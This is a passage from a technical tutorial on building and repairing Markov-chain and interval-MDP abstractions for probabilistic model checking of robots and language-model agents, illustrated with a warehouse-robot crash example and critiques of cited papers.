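Adding memory makes the chain exact only for the agent in the recordings. The new sensor, which avoids half of the harmless encounters, raises the share of stuck robots among those entering Close from 10% to 18%. This changes the Close-first row, so updating only the Clear row would still make the sensor look far better than it is. To predict the sensor's effect, the chain would have to separate passing from stuck robots at their first step in Close, which can't be done from the distance log.

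### Choosing a repair

Splitting Close is one of several repairs, and the recordings usually give some indication of which one to try.

| Repair | Sign that the chain needs it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add a missing variable, such as velocity | The past stops helping once moves are sorted by that variable | Someone has to think of the variable and record it |
| Add a timer | The chance of leaving a group changes with the time spent there, or with the step number | One copy of the state for each tick |
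| Remember the last k states | Tests reject every order below k but not order k | The number of probabilities grows exponentially with k |
| Hidden Markov model | Longer histories keep improving the prediction | The number of hidden states is a guess |
| Semi-Markov model | Lengths of stay aren't geometric, but events before entry don't matter | A whole distribution of lengths for each state |
| Separate chains for separate periods | Probabilities differ between periods, but each period passes the tests alone | Each chain gets only part of the data |

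Adding the missing variable is usually the easiest repair if the engineer can identify it. The robot described earlier keeps its direction nine times in ten in the middle distance band. Splitting that band by direction adds only one state and requires no new sensor, because the direction can be calculated from two successive positions. Delayed brakes require more states. If they respond after two steps and there are three possible commands, the state has to include the last two commands, which can mean nine copies of every position.

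*ProbGuard*'s kitchen agent needs a timer, for instance ten states that count the minutes since it left the kitchen. A timer can stop counting once further waiting makes no difference. The robot's timer stops at the second step in Close. A 50-step limit on the whole mission enlarges the model more, since it can require 50 copies of every state.

To remember the last k states, one makes each list of k groups a state of its own. The list "Clear, Close" can then move only to lists that begin with Close, and a model checker can treat the result as an ordinary chain. With m groups there are mᵏ lists, and each needs m − 1 free probabilities because its row adds up to 1. The total is

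mᵏ(m − 1)

For ten groups, this gives 90 probabilities for k = 1, 900 for k = 2 and 9,000 for k = 3. Recording 100 moves from each list would take at least 100,000 moves for k = 3, and far more in practice because some lists are rare. Much of this memory is also useless, as in the robot's Clear row. It is better to lengthen the memory only in groups where a test finds dependence on the past.

Separate chains suit conditions that the engineer can observe, such as day and night in the warehouse. The engineer can get an overall crash probability by averaging the two chains' results, weighted by the number of missions planned for each condition. For slow wear, a chain built from the last month's log may be enough.

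### Hidden states and lengths of stay

If nobody recorded the time of day, a *hidden Markov model* can represent it as a hidden state. The hidden states form a Markov chain, and each one produces the observed groups with certain probabilities. People usually fit such a model with the *Baum-Welch algorithm*, which starts from a guess and calculates how likely each hidden state is at every step of the recordings. It then uses these likelihoods as fractional counts to estimate new probabilities, and repeats. No round makes the recordings less likely under the model, but the algorithm can converge to a poor solution, so people run it from several starting guesses. *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021) applies the algorithm to MDPs.

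A model checker can work with the hidden states directly, treating the observed group as a label. Runtime monitoring is harder because the monitor can't observe which hidden state the agent is in, so it has to keep a running probability for each. In the warehouse, the probability of night would start at 50%. After ten moves that all stayed in Clear, it would have risen to 72%, and the estimated crash risk would have fallen from 9.0% to 7.5%.

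A *semi-Markov model* draws the next state and the length of the stay together. What happens next can depend on the current state and how long the agent has been there, but not on what happened before it entered. For the robot, 92% of visits to Close last one step, compared with 71% in the grouped chain, although the mean length is 1.4 steps in both. The length and the next state have to be drawn together because 1.1% of one-step visits end in a crash, compared with 50% of longer visits.

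PRISM and Storm can check such a model as a discrete-time chain if the engineer represents each length of stay with timer states. Suppose the robot takes a lift that always needs 30 steps. If the model used a single state with an exit probability of 1/30, the robot would have a 29% chance of leaving within the first ten steps. With thirty timer states, one for each step, it can't leave early.

### Learning the states by merging histories

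With all of these repairs, an engineer has to decide what the chain should remember. *State-merging* algorithms work this out from the recorded runs. The best known is Alergia, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, extended it to MDPs. For a Markov chain, it works as follows:

1. *Build a prefix tree.* The root is the start of a run, and every different history gets its own node. Runs that begin the same way share a path until they diverge. Each branch carries the number of runs that took it.
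2. *Compare futures.* Two nodes are compatible if they have the same label, if their next-step frequencies are close, and if the same holds for the nodes that follow them, all the way down the tree.
3. *Merge.* If a node is compatible with a state that the algorithm has already accepted, the two become one, and so do their matching successors. Otherwise, the node becomes a new state. Merging a node with one of its ancestors creates a loop.
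4. *Normalize.* Dividing the counts on each state's branches by their total gives the transition probabilities.

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) points out that one could normalize the tree without merging. The result would have no loops and would only repeat the recorded histories.

In step 2, let f₁ of the n₁ runs through one node, and f₂ of the n₂ runs through the other, continue with a given label. The two frequencies count as close if

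|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) × √(½ ln(2/ε))

The constant ε limits the chance that the test keeps two equivalent nodes apart. Lowering ε lets the test merge nodes that differ more, which makes the model smaller. Mao and colleagues choose ε using a score that rises with the model's fit to the data and falls with the number of states.

Alergia can recover hidden states from labels because it starts with complete label histories rather than individual labels. "Clear, Close" and "Clear, Close, Close" both end in the label Close, but they lead to different futures, so Alergia keeps them separate if it has enough runs. It therefore learns the states Close-first and Close-later without being given the split. It can't recover Close-passing and Close-stuck, because in the models it learns, the present state and the next label must determine the next state.

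With too few runs, Alergia merges states that it should keep apart. It treats two nodes as compatible unless it finds evidence that they differ, so a node with no recorded exits is compatible with every node that has the same label. In 110 robot missions, about 11 runs go straight to Close, and only one of these stays there for a second step. With ε = 0.05, Alergia keeps the nodes for the first and second steps apart only if their frequencies differ by more than 1.77, but frequencies can't differ by more than 1. Alergia therefore merges the nodes and returns the faulty grouped chain. The expected difference would exceed the limit only with roughly 600 missions.

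The simple order test easily found the same dependence in 110 missions. It pools all visits to Close, whereas Mao and colleagues' version of Alergia compares the original nodes of the tree, even after merging. An engineer with a short log should therefore also run an order test on the learned chain.

Mao and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated slot machines in which the player chooses which of three reels to spin. For a machine with ten spins, 72,250 recorded games were enough to find the true number of states, 1,727. This was an easy test of the merging, because the labels already contained the symbols on the reels and the number of spins.

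A second machine had two bar symbols on the middle reel that looked identical but affected the odds on the other reels differently. Alergia didn't separate them. After bars on the first two reels, the learned models gave a probability of 0.03 to 0.07 that the third would also show a bar, which the paper compares with a true value of 0.30. That comparison overstates the error, because 0.30 applies only if the favourable bar came up, and the probability with the other bar is 0.05. A player who spins the first reel and then the second can't tell which bar it is, and has a probability of 0.075. The hidden difference between the bars can't explain the models' error when the outer reels show bars and the middle one hasn't been spun. The true probability of a third bar is then 0.04, but the models gave 0.055 to 0.093.

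As the number of runs grows, the results converge to the true values for every property in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which describes single runs, such as "the agent eventually finishes". Mao and colleagues note that this doesn't extend to PCTL. For example, if the true crash probability is exactly 5%, tiny errors can keep changing whether the chain satisfies a 5% bound. Convergence requires that a finite model of the right kind produced the runs. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) states this assumption explicitly for Markov chains and adds that the runs must be independent.

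An algorithm that can choose its own experiments needs less data than a passive one. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) reports that its active method is more accurate than passive methods such as Alergia when both use the same amount of test data.

### Alergia on language-model agents

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) applies Alergia to language-model agents. A language model first proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the responses it receives. It then combines categories that mean the same thing and labels each recorded step with a pair of them. Alergia learns a Markov chain from the resulting sequences. *ATLAS* points out that, unlike *ProbGuard* and *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, its method doesn't need labels that have the Markov property, because Alergia's state merging can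 find hidden states behind them.

That is true in principle, but Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used only 20 runs of at most 20 turns for each task. One of the learned chains has 57 states, so there were on average no more than seven recorded steps per state. With ε = 0.05, if ten runs pass through each of two nodes, the nodes stay separate only if some frequency differs between them by more than 0.86. Most of the 57 states therefore probably reflect different labels rather than hidden memory. The chains may still help show people what an agent tends to do. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave model checking to future work, and it would need chains learned from much more data.

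### Learning predicates from runs

Another approach starts with a few large groups and splits them. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008) developed a version for probabilistic models in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*. The model checker looks for a violation of the property in a coarse model. If the real system can't produce this violation, the program splits the groups responsible for it and tries again.

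*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to language-model agents for which only recorded runs exist. Its program builds a tree of yes-or-no questions about the agent's variables, and each leaf of the tree is a state. The program picks the question that best predicts the agent's next tool call, measured by *information gain*, the reduction in uncertainty about that call. Suppose a coding agent commits its changes in half of the recorded situations and runs tests in the other half, which is one bit of uncertainty. If it commits exactly when the tests have passed, the question "have the tests passed?" removes the whole bit. The program then counts transitions, builds an MDP with the tools as actions, and passes it to Storm.

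Splitting states to predict the next action doesn't necessarily make them Markov. Suppose the warehouse robot brakes at every step in Close. Separating first steps from later ones then doesn't help predict the next action, so the tree keeps them together, although their crash risks differ by a factor of ten. The paper mentions that the tree could instead predict whether the run eventually violates the property, which would separate these steps.

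In the planned refinement, the program looks for a violating path that never occurs in the log and splits the group where the path first departs from the logged paths. Each move in the model comes from the log, so the path's absence from the log may mean that the grouping has lost some memory, or that the log is too short to include the path.

This refinement doesn't exist yet for probabilistic properties, so the published test covers only the initial tree. Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 normal runs of random file operations and 1,000 with anomalies. The program detected unusual run lengths and ratios of reading to writing, but it raised many false alarms about the ratios. The researchers suspect some states are too general. They don't report the number of false alarms or how accurate Storm's probabilities were, so the test gives little evidence about whether the chain can be used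 for verification.

### More memory or smaller cells

When the detailed state is continuous, such as a position, the engineer can reduce the error by using smaller cells or by including more past cells in the chain's state. Banse, Romao and Abate (2022), in *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems*, used samples to build chains with increasing memory. *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems via a Cantor-Kantorovich metric* (2024) made the memory adaptive and proved, under one assumption, that the chain can produce every finite sequence of cells that the original system can. The chain's probabilities can still be wrong.

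Banse, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-dependent abstractions of stochastic systems through the lens of transfer operators*, extended the approach to systems with random noise. In a two-dimensional system that drifts towards the origin while noise perturbs it, they found that with 25 cells, remembering two or three cells instead of one reduced the total variation distance from the true distribution for most of the 100 time steps.

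They then compared two models with 531,441 transition probabilities each. One had 729 cells and predicted the next cell from the present cell alone, and the other had 81 cells and predicted it from the present and previous cells. The second was more accurate, but the choice of cells may have helped it. The extra divisions in the 729-cell model all lie between −1 and 1 on each axis, and in the long run both coordinates are in that range only about 16% of the time. A 729-cell grid spread over the area where the system moves might have been more accurate.

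The paper also proves an upper bound on the error but notes that the bound often exceeds 1, the largest possible distance. The theory assumes that the system settles into one long-run distribution, so it doesn't apply directly to missions that end in either Done or Crash.

### Groupings trained to be nearly Markov

A neural network can also learn the grouping. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) record runs of a trained policy in a continuous environment. They train an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each state into a code from a finite set. At the same time, they train an MDP whose states are the codes, and a simpler policy that chooses actions based only on the code.

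Part of the training objective measures how far the codes are from being lumpable. For each state and action, it compares the distribution of the next code, obtained by taking a real step and encoding the new state, with the distribution the small MDP predicts from the old code. The *transition loss* L is the total variation distance between the two, averaged over the states the policy visits. For the robot's merged Close state, L would be about 0.05, compared with 0.009 for the nearly harmless merging of Clear with Close-passing.

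Putting all states into one group would make L zero, so a low loss isn't enough. Delgrange and colleagues therefore require every state to keep its label, which prevents a crash state from sharing a code with a safe state.

A small loss limits the error in discounted values, including a discounted crash probability. Let e be the average error over the visited states and γ the discount factor. After one step, the prediction can be off by L because the model moves to the wrong codes, and by another e because the values there are also inexact. So e ≤ γ(L + e), which gives

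e ≤ γL/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and L = 0.01, the bound is 0.99, which is too loose to be useful for a probability. To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point, L would have to be about 0.0001. As γ approaches 1, the bound grows without limit, so it can't be used for the undiscounted crash probability.

The error is also an average over visited states, so it can be large in a dangerous state that is rarely visited. The guarantee applies to the simpler policy, not to the original network, and it requires the detailed state to have the Markov property already. If the sensors omit velocity, compressing their readings can't recover it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) lists a successor by the same three researchers, *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), which trains with a different distance between distributions.

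### Retesting on fresh runs

A repaired chain, like a newly chosen grouping, needs to be tested on fresh missions. For the robot, the test is to sort the moves out of Close-later by the time already spent in Close. If the repair worked, robots in their second step in Close and robots in their fifth should crash and get free at the same rates, apart from sampling error.

The engineer can also use the new missions to check whether the repaired chain has too much memory, by comparing how probable each chain makes the recorded sequences. The old log is unsuitable for this check because a chain with more memory always fits it at least as well, even if the extra memory is useless. The repaired robot chain should make a typical new mission more than twice as likely as the old grouped chain does. A third-order chain with 9,000 probabilities estimated from a short log would probably do worse. Without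 smoothing, it would give a probability of zero to any new mission containing a move missing from that log.

Retraining the policy requires another retest, even if the states stay the same. If the new policy sometimes reverses for two steps to get past an obstacle, a robot in Close-later is no longer certain to be stuck, and the one extra bit may not be enough to restore the Markov property.

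## Replacing exact probabilities with upper and lower bounds

When no repair restores the Markov property, an engineer can still calculate bounds. A group whose members have different rows has no single correct row, but each entry has a range that covers all the members. For the robot's merged Close state, the ranges come from the rows of Close-passing and Close-stuck:

| Next state | From Close-passing | From Close-stuck | Range for Close |
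|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 0.1 | [0.1, 1] |
| Close | 0 | 0.8 | [0, 0.8] |
| Crash | 0 | 0.1 | [0, 0.1] |

A Markov chain with ranges in place of probabilities is called an *interval Markov chain*. An *interval MDP* has such ranges for every state and action. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, require the lower bounds in each row to add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so that at least one choice of probabilities within the ranges adds up to 1. In the Close row, these sums are 0.1 and 1.9.

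The grouping doesn't have to be lumpable. Given any history of groups, the robot in Close has some probability w of being stuck, so the true probabilities of its next move are an average of the two members' rows with weights w and 1 − w. Each probability therefore lies between the two members' values. But w changes with the history, so the bounds have to allow a different row at every visit to Close.

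### One step of the worst-case calculation

Infinitely many rows fit the ranges, but a model checker needs to consider only one of them at each step. The method is called *robust value iteration*. The program stores a value for each state, which is the highest crash probability it has found so far. To update a state, it does the following:

1. Give every successor the lower end of its range.
2. Hand out the remaining probability, starting with the successor that has the highest value. Fill each successor up to the upper end of its range before moving to the next, until the row adds up to 1.
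3. Average the successors' values with this row. The result is the state's new value.

For the best case, the program starts with the lowest value instead. In an interval MDP, it repeats the steps for each action and then picks an action.

Suppose the current values are 1 for Crash, 0.6 for Close and 0.4 for Clear. Clear is assigned its minimum probability of 0.1, which leaves 0.9. Of that, 0.1 goes to Crash and the other 0.8 to Close. The new value of Close is 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.62.

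The worst row is the one for Close-stuck, and it stays the worst in every round. With c and k for the probabilities of ever crashing from Clear and Close, the worst case satisfies

k = 0.1 + 0.8k + 0.1c

0.15c = 0.1k

which gives c = 0.5. In the best case, the robot always returns from Close to Clear and never crashes. The crash probability is therefore between 0 and 0.5. This range contains the true value of 1/11 but is very loose, because the upper end assumes that every encounter leaves the robot stuck and the lower end assumes that none does.

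The probability of a crash within ten steps is between 0 and 18.7%, and the true value is 2.2%. The earlier error bound for the ordinary grouped chain, 3.2% plus or minus 24 points, gave an upper limit of 27%. For a robot already in Close, the probability of eventually crashing is between 0 and 75%. This range includes both the 13.6% on entry and the 54.5% that applies later.

When the iteration starts crash values at 0, they rise towards the upper bound, so stopping too early gives a bound that is too low. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026), a program that builds interval MDPs from simulator data, avoids this by calculating a lower bound on the probability of success. This bound also rises from 0, so stopping early only makes the result more cautious.

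### Smaller groups and shorter horizons

Splitting a group narrows its ranges if the members of each new group are more alike. Suppose the robot also records its speed. Fast robots in Close are always passing, while slow ones include all the stuck robots and a third of the passing ones. The robot then moves from Clear to Close-fast with probability 0.06 and to Close-slow with probability 0.04. Only Close-slow still needs ranges, and the upper bound on the probability of ever crashing falls from 50% to 28.6%. Separating passing from stuck robots completely recovers the exact probability of 1/11.

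The split that restored the Markov property in the previous section doesn't help here. Close-first still contains both passing and stuck robots, so its ranges are as wide as before and the upper bound stays at 50%. The engineer would also have to know roughly what share of the robots entering Close are stuck. If that share is between 5% and 20%, the crash probability is between 4.8% and 16.7%.

The time limit can matter even more. Merging Clear with Close-passing caused almost no error in the ordinary chain. In the interval version, the merged state moves to Close-stuck with probability in [0, 0.01] and to Done with probability in [0, 0.05]. The upper bound on a crash within ten steps is 2.7%, close to the true 2.2%. Without a time limit, the upper bound is 100%, because the worst row always has probability 0 for Done, so the mission continues until the robot crashes.

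Bahmani and colleagues call an interval model *stable* if every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. In a stable model, the ranges can't remove a transition, so the graph search that finds certain and impossible outcomes works as in an ordinary MDP. Bahmani and colleagues use this to check properties of infinite runs, such as reaching a target again and again, on models with up to 14.9 million transitions. Both of the robot's groupings are unstable. Grouping will often make a model unstable, because one member of a group can make a move that another can't.

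Ranges also do not capture dependence between rows. Suppose the floor is either wet or dry for a whole mission. On a wet floor, the robot gets stuck from Clear with probability 0.015 per step and then crashes with probability 0.05 per step. On a dry floor, these probabilities are 0.005 and 0.15. If a stuck robot frees itself with probability 0.1 per step in both cases, the crash probability per mission is 9.1% on the wet floor and 5.7% on the dry one. The interval model gives an upper bound of 15.3% because it combines the wet floor's chance of getting stuck with the dry floor's chance of crashing.

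Maaz and Chan (2025) keep such links in *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*. A machine-learning model calculates all of a chain's transition probabilities from one set of inputs, such as a patient's age and test results. They then use bilinear programming, an optimization method, to search for the inputs that give the worst result for the whole chain. This suits a condition that is unknown but constant, so it doesn't solve the problem with Close, where the correct row changes during the mission.

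### MOSAIC: controllers with faults

When positions and speeds are continuous, it is impossible to list every state in a group and look up its transition probabilities. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) presents MOSAIC, which calculates bounds from the neural network and a known model of the environment. MOSAIC uses *abstract interpretation*, a method of calculating with sets of states instead of single states.

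The policy and the environment are both deterministic, so all the randomness comes from faults in the controller. In the experiments, the controller executed each action twice instead of once with probability 0.2. The groups are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable. From a box of starting states, the program works as follows:

1. *Find where the network picks each action.* The program adds a layer to the network whose output is negative if the network picks a given action and positive if it doesn't. It then calculates limits on this output over the whole box. If both limits are negative, the network picks the action everywhere in the box. If both are positive, it picks the action nowhere. Otherwise, the program halves the box and tries again.
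2. *Move each piece.* The program calculates a box that contains every state the agent could reach by executing the action once, and another for executing it twice. They get probabilities 0.8 and 0.2.
3. *Repeat up to the step limit.* A box that overlaps the failure region at all counts as a failure.
4. *Solve for the worst case.* PRISM computes the highest probability of failure.

This model needs no ranges, because all the states in a piece lead to the same action and therefore have the same fault probabilities. But the agent could be in any piece of the box, so the program builds an MDP in which each option stands for one piece, and PRISM takes the worst option. The options are therefore possible positions, not actions of the agent.

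Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two tasks: balancing a pendulum, which has two state variables, and balancing a pole on a cart, which has four. They could check up to seven steps. The MDP had up to about 160,000 states for the pendulum and 75,000 for the cart. The pendulum's grew to about 225,000 after the program split the riskier starting boxes 50 times. The calculations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart.

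For part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound on the probability of failure was zero, and the splitting enlarged this part. A bound of zero proves that the agent can't fail within seven steps from any of the infinitely many states in that part, which no number of simulated runs can prove. But seven steps is very short for agents that trained on episodes of up to 1,000 steps. One reason for the short horizon is that each new box must contain every state the agent could reach, and it usually contains some the agent can't reach. These extra states carry over into the next step, so the boxes soon overlap the failure region.

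### Policies that choose at random

A stochastic policy can give slightly different action probabilities in every state, so no finite division of the state space will produce regions where those probabilities are constant. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give each action a range of probabilities in each region and build an interval MDP. The environment is again known and deterministic, and the policy is now the only source of randomness.

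The network gives each action j a score zⱼ and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The program uses *mixed-integer linear programming* to find the range of each score within a group. This method finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Each neuron outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A variable that is 0 or 1 records which case applies, and the rest of the network is linear. With k actions, the program solves 2k such problems per group.

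An action's probability is highest when its own score is at its maximum and all the others are at their minimum. If two actions both have scores between 0 and 1, this gives each a probability between 27% and 73%. These bounds always contain the true probability, but they can be wider than necessary. For example, if the two scores are always equal, the true probability is always 50%. The formula printed in the paper uses 1 minus the minimum for the other scores, which must be a mistake. For two scores fixed at 0, it would give an upper bound of 27% on a probability of 50%.

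The program then splits any group in which some action's range is wider than a threshold φ. It samples 1,000 states from the group, computes the network's action probabilities for them, and looks for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones. Confirming that a range is narrow enough requires the optimization, because sampling can only show that a range is too wide.

The groups can be rectangles, octagons or more general polyhedra with sides in directions chosen for the task. If an existing group completely contains a new one, an optional shortcut reuses the existing group. The table shows some of the results.

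| Task | Steps | Shape | φ | Reuse | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, few starts | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Bouncing ball, many starts | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 63% | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, many starts | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.6% | 91 |
| Bouncing ball, many starts | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.5 | No | 12% | 52 |
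| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 3.1% | 152 |
| Cruise control | 7 | General | 0.33 | Yes | 47% | 70 |
| Cruise control | 7 | General | 0.33 | No | 3.8% | 113 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 5.7% | 71 |
| Pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 5.7% | 69 |

In the first task, the agent must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it with a paddle. The second and fourth rows give upper bounds of 63% and 0 for the same policy and the same starts, so a high upper bound is poor evidence that a policy is unsafe. The method doesn't give a lower bound, because it counts a group as failed even if only a corner of the group overlaps the failure region. Simulating the policy would show roughly how much of the 3.1% bound for cruise control comes from actual failures.

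Most of the horizons are the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. For cruise control, seven steps are too few to judge the policy. The starting states include a car 3 metres behind another and closing at 4 metres per second. It can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 8 metres to match speeds, and no policy can prevent a collision. The upper bound can be as low as 3.1% only because the seven steps end before the collision.

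### Training on groups from the start

Much of this work goes into finding out what the network does across a group of states. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, avoid it by dividing the state space into cells before training and giving the network the cell instead of the exact state. The policy then has the same action probabilities throughout a cell, so one query to the network is enough to find them. The program can also reuse cells when it builds the model, which limits the number of states.

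Yang and colleagues report tighter upper bounds over longer horizons than the best earlier method. But their method requires a policy trained in this way, so it can't check an agent already trained on exact states. A policy that takes only cells as input may also perform worse, because it can't respond to differences within a cell.

### Ranges from recorded moves

Without a written model of the environment, the ranges have to come from data. A range must cover every state in a cell, but the recordings contain only some of them. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* by assuming a known *Lipschitz constant* L. If two states are a distance r apart and the agent takes the same action in both, with the same random disturbance, the next states are at most L × r apart.

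Each recorded move then provides information about the whole cell it started from. The program draws a ball around the recorded next state, with a radius of L times the distance from the recorded state to the farthest point of its cell. The same disturbance would have led into this ball from anywhere in the cell. If the ball lies entirely inside a target cell, the move counts towards the lower end of that cell's range. If the ball only touches the target cell, the move counts towards the upper end. The program then widens the range at both ends to allow for sampling error.

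In a simulated parking task with 144 cells, Nazeri and colleagues used 200 million recorded moves. Building the model took 72 minutes, and solving it in PRISM took less than a second. The bounds were useless until the team divided each cell into four or nine smaller ones for the calculation, which made the balls smaller. With nine smaller cells per original cell, there were on average about 1,300 moves for each combination of small cell and control input.

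DARSY builds on this method and reduces two causes of loose bounds. The first is that a cell's upper bound is above zero even if no recorded move reached it. With 1,000 moves and 95% confidence, that bound is about 0.4%, so with thousands of such cells the worst case can assign a lot of probability to places the agent never goes. DARSY therefore uses a separate first batch of moves to find the plausible next cells, and treats any move outside them as a failure. The second cause is a ball that straddles two cells. Such a ball may still lie entirely inside a block of neighbouring cells, so DARSY can also limit the block's total probability.

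*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) reduces the number of ranges by treating each coordinate of the next state separately. With three coordinates and 20 intervals for each, each state-action pair needs 60 ranges instead of 8,000. The coordinates must be independent given the present state and action, and a Lipschitz bound must be known for each. A wheel slip that changes a robot's position and heading together would violate the independence assumption.

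Nazeri and colleagues and Badings and colleagues both use the ranges to compute a new policy with a guarantee, rather than to check a trained one. Extending the method to a trained network is easiest if the network's actions vary smoothly with the state, because the agent and environment together then have a Lipschitz constant too. A network that switches between "left" and "right" has no such constant at the switching point, where two nearly identical states can have very different successors. The method would have to divide the cells along these boundaries, as in MOSAIC.

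### Differences within a group and sampling error

The ranges in the robot's table cover differences between the members of a group, while the ranges that FACT calculates from transition counts cover sampling error. Both kinds look the same in a model file, and a model checker treats them the same way.

With a million recorded missions, a 95% range for the probability of moving from the robot's merged Close state to Crash would be extremely narrow and centred on 3.6%. It would exclude the actual probabilities, which are 0 for a passing robot and 10% for a stuck one.

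Suppose a program has 1,000 recorded moves out of a cell. Of the balls it draws, 60 lie entirely inside the target cell and 140 at least touch it. The 95% limits for these counts give a range of 4.6% to 16.3%. With 100,000 moves in the same proportions, the range would be 5.9% to 14.2%. More moves could never make it narrower than 6% to 14%, because the remaining width comes from the size of the cell. Smaller cells would narrow it, but each would contain fewer moves, which would increase the sampling error.

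A guarantee from data has to cover both kinds of uncertainty in all the ranges at once. Nazeri and colleagues allow each range a 0.0005% chance of being wrong. Their model has fewer than 10,000 ranges, so the probability that all the ranges are correct is at least 95%. If they are, the calculated bound holds for every state in the starting cell.

### What the bounds still assume

Grouping states no longer has to preserve the Markov property, but the process before grouping must still have it. Bacci and Parker's method also needs a correct model of the environment. The data-driven methods replace that model with a Lipschitz constant and assume that the random disturbances are independent from one step to the next. Badings and colleagues give wind and wheel slip as examples of disturbances, but a gust or an oil patch can last for several steps. If the Lipschitz constant is too small, the balls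 are too, and the guarantee can fail no matter how many moves were recorded. For a language-model agent whose state is a conversation, it isn't clear how to measure the distance between states.

An interval model can account for a missing variable if someone knows how much the variable can change the probabilities. In the warehouse where the robot moves from Clear to Close with probability 0.06 at night and 0.14 during the day, the engineer can use the range [0.06, 0.14] without recording the time. With passing and stuck robots modelled separately, the crash probability is then between 5.7% and 12.3%, even for missions that run from night into day. But if the true probability rises to 0.2 during a busy shift, the crash probability is 16.7%, which is above this range.
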